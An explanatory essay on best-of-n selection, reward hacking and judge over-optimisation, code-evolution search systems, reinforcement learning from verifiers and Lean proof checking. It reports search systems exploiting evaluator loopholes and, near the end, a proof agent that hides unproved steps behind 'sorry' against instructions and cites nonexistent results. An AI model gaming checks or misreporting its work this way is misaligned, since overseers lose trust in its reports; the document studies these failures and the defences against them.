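A set of ten candidates seldom includes a worthless one, so selection usually works. A set of a hundred includes at least one 63% of the time, and when it does, the judge always picks a worthless candidate. The winning score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. This is *overfitting the judge*, which means choosing candidates for features that raise the score without raising true quality. AI researchers usually call it reward hacking or over-optimisation.

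As the number of candidates $n$ grows, the winner's quality approaches that of the candidates with the very highest scores. Over-selection therefore lowers the winner's quality whenever those candidates are worse than the typical winner from a smaller pool. This can happen even if the judge is right about almost every candidate, because only the top of its ranking matters when $n$ is large.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible curves for true quality as $n$ increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They also state a theorem that, for best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, the curve never changes direction more than once, whatever the relation between score and quality. The theorem holds if true quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the example of the 1% of worthless candidates, but it can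 fail otherwise. Suppose the good candidates are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the judge's scores, plus those in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good candidate is 40% with one candidate, 56% with five, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains the four curves for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n sampling succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. When the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the result depends on the groups' average scores for small $n$ and on the spread of their scores for large $n$.

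| | Right answers' scores vary more | Wrong answers' scores vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers score higher on average | Rises throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Falls, then rises | Falls throughout |

The highest of $n$ scores from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Setting this equal for right answers ($\mu_c,\sigma_c$) and wrong ones ($\mu_w,\sigma_w$) gives the approximate point at which the wrong answers catch up:

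$$n^{*}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at around 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, this happens at around seven, although the approximation is poor for such small numbers. All these distributions have light tails, so light tails alone don't protect a user. The harm arises because the judge's scores vary more for wrong answers than for right ones.

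That pattern seems common. Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score existing collections of 10,000 answers, covering 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows the rise and fall directly. The experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to generate up to 512 answers to each GSM8K school mathematics problem, and a reward model to select among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 answers. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer near the top of 1,000 candidates, although the answer was wrong because it halved the wrong person's laundry. A short, correct answer to another problem ranked 976th out of 1,000.

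### Average quality and win rate

Best-of-n sampling looks better if we measure how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one, rather than how good it is on average. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that this *win rate* is often the more natural measure, because people train reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers and there may be no true numerical quality to average.

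Sriraman and Block measure the judge's error $\varepsilon$ by how often it disagrees with the true preference between two ordinary answers. The best of 100 candidates is at most 100 times as likely as a single draw to be any particular answer, so a judge that misranks 0.1% of ordinary pairs may misrank up to 10% of the pairs that include such a winner. The loss from these errors grows with the number of candidates $n$, but another part of the loss shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer. They prove that when $n$ balances the two, no other method that only draws candidates and reads their scores has a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

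Earlier work had found best-of-n sampling worse than more complicated methods on average quality. The two conclusions are compatible because win rate counts every loss equally. If selection makes an answer slightly better 95 times out of 100 and disastrous the other five times, the win rate is 95%, but the average quality may well fall. Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure for chat replies but a poor one for software that controls a medical device. Even the win rate falls if $n$ is too large.

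### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on fresh data. In the example of the 1,000 equal programs, a second set of 100 questions would show that the winner's true accuracy is close to 50%. This corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the choice. Using all 200 questions for selection would reduce the winner's false lead from 16 percentage points to about 11, but would leave the developer with no unbiased estimate of its accuracy. If the developer sees the second score, rejects the winner and tries the runner-up, the second set is also being used for selection and no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

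*Limiting n* works when quality rises and then falls, but the developer has to know where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues find it by solving

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true quality of candidates at percentile $u$ of the judge's scores. For the judge with 1% of worthless candidates at the top, the answer is between nine and ten. The method needs a sample of candidates with known true quality, which may be expensive. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one that stood in for the truth, on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. It found the peak where there was one. Where a small model's scores always pointed away from the truth, the best policy was not to select at all.

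Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop generating candidates that doesn't require known answers. After at least 32 candidates, software fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the higher one as the scores of right answers. It stops generating if the lower curve is wider and $n$ has passed the estimated $n^{*}$. On problems where accuracy would otherwise have fallen, the rule improved the results and saved computing time. On the others, it did not improve accuracy. The rule assumes that right answers score higher on average, so it can't detect a judge that scores wrong answers higher.

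Sriraman and Block suggest drawing many candidates and picking one at random from the top fraction. For example, a user might draw 1,000 candidates and pick at random from the best 50. Drawing 10,000 and picking from the best 500 is equally selective, so the result doesn't get worse as the pool grows. But the user still has to choose the fraction, which is about as hard as choosing $n$.

Another approach is to *penalise unfamiliar candidates*, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable about answers unlike those it learned from. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, so they subtract a multiple of the error from that answer's score. Each entry below gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512 candidates.

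| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K but didn't eliminate it. On the other two sets, which were unlike the problems used to train the network, selection worked better without the reward model than with it. Some of the penalty's success may come from favouring answers in the requested format, which the grading depended on.

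The penalty requires an extra network and extra computation for each candidate. A more serious drawback for anyone looking for new ideas is that it also penalizes good ideas nobody has had before, because they are unfamiliar too. Rewarding familiarity makes sense in school mathematics, where the right methods are well known, but in research it could remove the candidates that make a large search worthwhile.

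Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring several to agree filters out fewer bad candidates than it would if their mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, three judges that each accept every good candidate and 10% of the bad ones would all accept only 0.1% of the bad ones. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight.

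Iyengar then compared a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random. The majority accepted 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%. Because acceptance of wrong answers grew by a larger factor, the extra verdicts did not help, and the final success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and the success rate with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 percentage points.

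For judges that give scores, a standard formula shows how much averaging can help. If each of $k$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

In the earlier case where quality and error have equal variance, half of the winner's lead is real. Averaging nine judges whose errors are independent raises the real share to 90%. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging nine raises it only to 64%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 67%.

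This may explain why *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that repeated evaluation, finer scoring scales and separate criteria improve selection on long tasks in which an agent uses tools or writes code. Repetition removes the random part of a judge's error, and separate criteria may make the remaining errors less alike. *FUSE* (2026), which combines several judges without labelled examples, adds that a judge may be strong on one question and weak on another. Extra verdicts also use computing time that could have gone to generating more candidates.

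### Signs of a real gain

A rising best score is not evidence of improvement, because the best score in a pool never falls as candidates are added. The most useful check is a second measure that played no part in the selection. Suppose the winner leads by 10 points on the selector's score. A lead of 5 points on the second measure would be an ordinary case of the winner's curse, in which the gain is real but smaller than it first appeared. A lead of zero would suggest that selection had found only noise, and a deficit would suggest that the judge rewards something harmful. The second measure must have different weaknesses from the first. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the wrong programs in their study if they had used the original tests both to select programs and to evaluate them.

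It helps to repeat the check at several values of $n$, for instance by having experts examine a few dozen winners from pools of 1, 10 and 100. If true quality levels off while the score keeps climbing, the extra candidates are mostly adding error. If quality falls, $n$ is already too large.

Developers can also calculate the top score that luck alone would produce. If 1,000 equally good programs average 50% on 100 questions, the best will score about 66% by luck, so a top score of 67% is little evidence that the winner is better than the others. A score of 80% would be six standard deviations above the average and very hard to explain by chance.

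With a pass-or-fail judge, the best safeguard is to measure $f$ by submitting candidates known to be bad. If none of 300 passes, $f$ is probably below 1%. That is reassuring when the hit rate is 50%, but when the hit rate is 0.01%, an $f$ just under 1% would still make about 99% of the accepted candidates wrong. The bad candidates should be the generator's own failures, since a strong model's mistakes pass far more often than a weak one's.

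Comparing the winners with a random sample of candidates can show what the judge is rewarding. If the winners are much longer, a developer can shorten a few without changing their content and score them again. A large drop in their scores means the judge was rewarding length.

The number of failures before a program passes also affects how likely it is to be correct. In the earlier example, half of the tasks have a hit rate of 50%, half have a hit rate of 0.1%, and the tests pass 1% of wrong programs. A program that passes on the first attempt at a task is correct 97% of the time. One that passes only after 100 failures is correct about 9% of the time, because the task is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

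## Searching in rounds and training on the winners

Best-of-n sampling keeps only the winner. It discards a program that passes nine tests out of ten along with one that doesn't run at all, and the next attempt starts from nothing. A search in rounds builds on the near misses, so it can reach solutions that no practical number of independent attempts would find.

In a well-known example from *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins gave a computer the task of typing METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, using 26 letters and a space. There are $27^{28}$, or about $10^{40}$, possible phrases of that length. A machine typing ten million random phrases a second since the beginning of the universe would have produced fewer than $10^{25}$ of them.

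Dawkins's program instead copied one random phrase many times, with occasional errors, and kept whichever copy was closest to the target. It then copied that one, and so on. By generation 30 it had METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and it reached the target in generation 43. Dawkins called this *cumulative selection*.

A simpler version shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a program replaces one randomly chosen character at a time with a random one, and undoes the change if it makes fewer characters correct. When $m$ characters are wrong, each change has a probability of $m/28 \times 1/27$ of correcting one. Starting with every character wrong, the average number of changes is

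$$\sum_{m=1}^{28}\frac{28\times 27}{m}\approx 2{,}970$$

Random typing has to get all 28 characters right at once, so the odds against each one multiply, while cumulative selection gets them right one at a time, so the waiting times add up. Specifying the target phrase takes about 133 bits of information, and picking the best of a million phrases supplies at most 20. Spread over 43 generations, though, 133 bits is only about 3 per generation.

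This works only if the score rewards partial success. If the score depended only on whether the whole phrase was right, every wrong phrase would score zero, and searching in rounds would be no better than typing at random. The thief with the stolen bank card has this problem, because the machine accepts or rejects the whole code. If it displayed the number of correct digits, the thief could change one digit at a time and would need at most 37 guesses instead of 10,000.

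Dawkins acknowledged that the example is misleading in one way, since the program compares each phrase with a stored answer and evolution has no such target. A useful search doesn't have the answer either, but it may still have a way to tell which of two candidates is better. For example, a computer can time two programs without knowing how fast the fastest possible program is. Each improvement must also be small enough for the generator to find. A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a solution that every small change makes worse, even if a much better one exists.

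### One round of code evolution

*Code evolution* applies cumulative selection to computer programs, with a language model making the changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a prominent system of this kind, also called AlphaEvolve. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that checks a packing and adds up the radii. A round then goes as follows:

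1. The system chooses parents from its database of earlier programs, usually ones with high scores.
2. It puts the parents and their results into a prompt, along with the user's instructions, and a language model writes a changed program.
3. The system runs the new program, which outputs the position and radius of each circle.
4. The evaluator rejects the packing if circles overlap or stick out of the square, and otherwise scores it by the sum of the radii.
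5. The system stores successful programs with their scores, so that later rounds can use them as parents.

If the system always chose the best program as the parent, the search could get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. In an island model, several groups of programs evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories by features such as length and complexity, and keeps the best one in each category. A short program with a new idea can then survive even if a long, polished one scores higher.

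Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In one case, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The search program that found this method came from 15 successive changes.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They usually had it write programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve the best solution so far, and its score is the best result it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The search builds on earlier solutions as well as earlier programs, so a program that makes large,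 rough improvements may do well early on, and one that makes fine adjustments may do well later.

"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" reports that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, one possible score was the number of touching pairs. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster, because it also rewards moving two cylinders closer together before they touch.

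In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) gave partial credit on a problem that doesn't naturally offer any. The task is to fill a grid with zeros and as many ones as possible, without any three rows and three columns having ones in all nine cells where they cross. Each program produces two grids. The first must obey this rule and scores higher the more ones it has. The second may break the rule, but earns partial credit if it does so less often than expected for its number of ones.

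The search cost under $30 per grid size. It settled three previously unknown values, such as 116 ones for an 11-by-21 grid, and gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes. When tested on sizes where the answer was already known, it found the best grid for only four of seven, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved.

A better generator needs fewer rounds. Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one on an easy problem and never found the most elaborate solutions to a harder problem. However, runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that weaker models add variety that selection can use.

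Repeated rounds also let a search exploit a flaw in the evaluator. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only certain points, the search may find a function that dips below zero between them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such loopholes.

### How much does the elaborate search add?

Many of these systems have dozens of settings, and their developers seldom compare them with simpler methods. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One, independent sampling, generated up to 2,000 programs per problem and kept the best. The other, a sequential method, generated 20 programs, picked three at random from those that ran, and put them and their scores into the prompt for each of the next 20. It started afresh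 after ten generations, and it selected programs by score only when picking the final winner.

Each method had $20 per problem to spend on language models from the same family, and the prompts contained little expert advice. The nine problems came from the original AlphaEvolve work. Lower is better for the four marked ↓. The AlphaEvolve column is for reference only, because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

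| Problem | Independent sampling | Simple sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
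| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Ratio of distances between 16 points ↓ | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and lost on five, while the simple sequential method won on four and lost on three. On the other two problems, all three methods found the same answer. This is reasonable evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery adds little at this budget, but it doesn't show that the sequential method is better, because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem.

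The results were generally close except for the kissing number, which is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell how much of that lead came from AlphaEvolve's search method and how much from a larger budget or better advice. Gideoni and colleagues argue that their findings probably hold at larger budgets too. They cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs.

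The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. With 50 programs per task, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems. The sequential method beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a limit of 24 hours each. Independent sampling beat AIDE in only two, so showing the model earlier attempts does seem to help there.

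Other comparisons suggest that search design does matter somewhat. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got better and steadier results than other systems on the same budget by having the model write several different programs in each call. They ran every method five times per task, which matters because results vary considerably between runs.

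### Changing what there is to search

Gideoni and colleagues suspected that the methods tied because the way people had set up each problem limited how good a result could be, and all the methods could reach that limit. They tested this on the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, a description of $f$ as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If neither $f$ nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero, the product $A(f)A(\hat f)$ can't fall below some constant, whose exact value is unknown. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on the constant, and a smaller bound is better.

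Mathematicians had obtained a bound of 0.3523 with functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{3}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are standard polynomials and the search has to find the coefficients $\alpha_n$. AlphaEvolve and all three of the other methods improved this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and extended the sum from four terms to eight. All three methods they ran now found 0.3482, again for $20 each. The human change therefore made possible an improvement roughly twenty times as large as the one from search alone, and the choice of search method made no difference.

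The new bound was not a record, because Georgiev and colleagues report that mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of functions, described by the points where the function touches zero. When AlphaEvolve searched that family with more such points allowed, it reached 0.3216. *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* (2026) still lists that as the best known bound, giving its square root, 0.5671, although Georgiev and colleagues mention an unpublished bound of 0.3102. This supports Gideoni and colleagues' conclusion, because a better description of the problem again helped much more than a better search had.

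Advice in the prompt can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as that circles of different sizes probably work best. It found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would still succeed one time in five.

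The same hints made the two simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. If each system uses its own prompt, a comparison may therefore measure the prompts rather than the systems.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a clearer effect when they asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points with a certain geometric property. It did poorly until they told it that a much smaller set existed, without saying how to build one. It then improved immediately and eventually found sets of that size. In their experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, so some of the credit clearly belongs to the person who frames the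 problem.

### Choosing agent designs on a noisy test

In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues searched for *agent designs*, programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each design could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The search methods scored each design by running it three times on each 2024 question, and kept the best designs. Gideoni and colleagues then tested these on the 2025 questions.

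The winning designs from ShinkaEvolve, ADAS (another system) and independent sampling all did worse on the new questions than a majority vote, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. The designs' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two years, while the majority vote's fell by about 5.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the fall that all the designs shared. The winner's curse can explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 attempts at each question to reduce the random variation in a design's score to half a percentage point. By that estimate, the variation with three attempts is at least 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good designs would beat the average by about 5 points through luck alone. When the researchers retested the winning designs with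 ten attempts per question, the scores on the 2024 questions fell too, and ShinkaEvolve's design was no better than the one from independent sampling.

To fix this, they tested every design briefly and then retested the top 20% more thoroughly. They also compared the designs' whole ranges of scores, not only their averages. With these changes, independent sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote of ten. Better testing therefore helped more than a more elaborate search had, but the result only roughly matched majority voting, which needs no search.

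### Moving the selector's information into the generator

In all these systems, the language model never changes. A new search can use what an earlier one found only if someone puts it in the prompt. *Reinforcement learning from a verifier* changes the model. The model writes several answers, often eight, to each of many problems, and the verifier marks them. Software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that answers like those that passed become more likely and answers like those that failed less likely. The cycle repeats with the changed model.

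Suppose, as an idealised case, that training makes the model produce exactly the answers the verifier would have accepted, in the same proportions. Its new hit rate is then the share of accepted candidates that are good, which the user could previously get only by generating many answers and checking them. With the test suite that passes every good program and 1% of bad ones, a hit rate of 1% would rise to 50%. The model now does the verifier's filtering in advance, much like Campbell's vicarious selectors, but it has also learned the verifier's mistakes. The other 50% of its answers are bad programs that pass the tests, so running the same tests again would not remove any.

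Real training achieves much less than this. But unlike selection, training on one problem may raise a model's hit rate on others, including problems that have no verifier.

The method needs some successes to learn from. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, all eight will fail 99.2% of the time. The verifier then gives every answer the same score, so there is nothing to reinforce.

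### New abilities or better odds?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that such training makes models succeed more often on problems they could already solve, without enabling them to solve new ones. On mathematics, programming and visual problems, trained models did better than their untrained versions with one attempt, but the untrained versions overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics and science problems, an untrained model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In another experiment, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the success rate within 256 attempts.

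The untrained model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The untrained model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers, so it might well have produced them itself.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the untrained model had correctly answered 25 very hard ones, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model had also correctly answered 25, with valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 23. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

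By contrast, training on the answers of a *stronger* model, which AI researchers call distillation, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Those answers contain methods that the weaker model rarely or never produces, whereas a verifier can only grade what that model has written.

Later studies confirm much of this but disagree with the general conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more that it had solved were no longer solved after training, so the total hid the gains. Some of the apparent gains may be problems that were already solvable, since a problem with a 0.5% success rate has a 28% chance of no success in 256 attempts. In a more convincing experiment, a model trained only on problems it had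 failed in all eight attempts solved more problems within 256 attempts than the untrained model did on difficult sets.

The losses seem to be greatest on problems that the untrained model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains these losses with a simplified setting in which a problem has one common wrong approach and one rare right approach. Training may lock the model into the wrong approach before it has sampled a right answer. This is not an issue on easy problems, where right answers are common, or on impossible ones, which the untrained model never solved.

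*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a much larger model, with a trillion weights. Its success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success with one attempt kept rising. Training first increased the range of problems the model could solve, then made it more reliable within that range. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its subtitle, that every gain with one attempt lowers success with many. A rule without exceptions is hard to reconcile with the early phase of Ring-Zero's training or with the BoxNet puzzle, because both measures improved in each case.

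Training might also enable a model to solve problems that are far too hard for it at first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a *curriculum*, a series of problems that leads up to the hard ones. Suppose a problem requires two unusual steps, and the model takes each with probability 1 in 1,000. The hit rate is then one in a million, and training on that problem alone will hardly ever produce a success. If easier problems reward each step separately and training raises both probabilities to a half, the hit rate on the hard problem becomes one in four. The easier problems provide partial credit, as the count of correct characters did for the weasel phrase.

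Whether that would count as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A language model gives some probability to nearly every text, so in a sense it could produce the solution from the start, just as random typing could produce the weasel phrase. Yue and colleagues accept this, so they count successes within a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, a model that goes from one success in a million to one in four has gained a new ability, while one that goes from 20% to 90% has become more reliable. Most of the measured gains are of the second kind, but newer experiments show that training can also produce the first.

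### Training during a single search

Some systems combine the two methods and train the model while it searches for a solution to one problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran 50 steps of 512 attempts each and trained the model after every step. Most attempts start from an earlier solution. The system gives priority to starting points that have led to a very good result, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. A run costs about $500.

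Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the *average* score, but a search needs only one excellent solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore have the training maximise

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best attempts count. When $\beta$ is close to zero, this amounts to maximising the average. When $\beta$ is 5, an attempt that scores 1 has about 148 times the weight of one that scores 0. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, since too high a value makes early training unstable.

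They compared the method with independent sampling and OpenEvolve, giving each the same language model and 25,600 attempts. The last column shows the running time, in microseconds, of a GPU program that contestants had tried to speed up.

| Method | Erdős's overlap ↓ | First autocorrelation ↓ | Second autocorrelation | Chip program ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 | 1,371 |
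| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | not tested |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | not tested |
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | 5,390 |
| Training during the search | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 1,161 |

Independent sampling beat AlphaEvolve's published result on Erdős's problem, which fits the findings of Gideoni and colleagues. On the chip task, the program it produced was nearly four times slower than the best human entry, while the system that trained during the search beat that entry by 15%. How much it helps to learn from earlier attempts therefore depends heavily on the problem.

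The trained system also builds on earlier solutions, so comparing it with independent sampling doesn't isolate the effect of training. OpenEvolve builds on earlier solutions without training, and it did worse than the trained system on all three mathematical problems. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing an answer, so this result probably overstates the value of training. The trained system also failed to beat the best humans in a second chip contest. The organisers of the first contest noted that the winning program stores some numbers at low precision, which the rules allow but which could cause errors in full-scale use.

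Training on one problem may help with others. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) trained a small model during its search and improved on AlphaEvolve's results for circle packing and the first autocorrelation inequality. The trained model also searched better on other problems. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, ThetaEvolve set its record on the inequality by refining AlphaEvolve's solution, and did slightly worse than AlphaEvolve when it started from scratch.

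Training a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute. Jiang and Qu (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, reduce the compute needed by splitting the generator into two models. A small model proposes a change of strategy, and a much larger one turns the proposal into a working program. They train only the small model, using the scores.

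## Mathematical results and the count of failed attempts

A search can exploit flaws in a loose evaluator, but a proof checker has very few. When several models attempt the same theorems on the same budget and one checker evaluates all their proofs, differences in the results come from the models. Mathematics is therefore the best field for measuring what a generator contributes, as long as researchers also count the failed attempts.

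### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof starts from a formal statement of the theorem, which Lean treats as a *goal*, something still to be proved. The proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, one tactic might write the numbers as 2a and 2b, which leaves the goal of finding a number whose double is 2a + 2b. The next supplies a + b, and another does the algebra. Once no goals remain, a small program called the *kernel* checks the complete proof against Lean's rules of logic.

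Lean also has a tactic named "sorry", which closes any goal without proving it. People use it to mark gaps they mean to fill later. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, examined a sample of their AI agent's failures on open problems. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one helper statement that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then closed it with "sorry". It did this even when instructed not to. In other cases it left a gap and described the missing step as an established result that did not exist. A referee reading ordinary prose might miss either problem, but a program can find every "sorry" instantly.

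A model that only needs its file to be accepted might also find a way around the check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore used a stricter program, Comparator, in *FrontierMath Erdős*. It requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to be identical to a trusted copy, so a model can't redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and reruns the whole proof through the kernel in an environment the model can't reach.

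### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot compare a formal statement with what a mathematician meant, so a single ambiguous word can cause trouble. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, but for an infinite set that share has several definitions. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up 9% of the numbers up to 99, 91% of those up to 999, and 9% of those up to 9,999. The share never settles, so the set has no *natural density*. Its *lower density* is about 9% and its *upper density* about 91%.

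The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems that AI developers now use as tests. Two of them, numbers 125 and 741 on a website that collects them, were originally worded in terms of "density" without specifying which kind. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent first solved both for natural density. The wording now specifies lower density for problem 125 and upper density for one part of problem 741, and the agent solved those versions too. That part of problem 741 is roughly whether a set whose pairwise sums have positive density can be split into two sets with the same property. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the answer is no for natural density, yes for upper density, and unknown for lower density.

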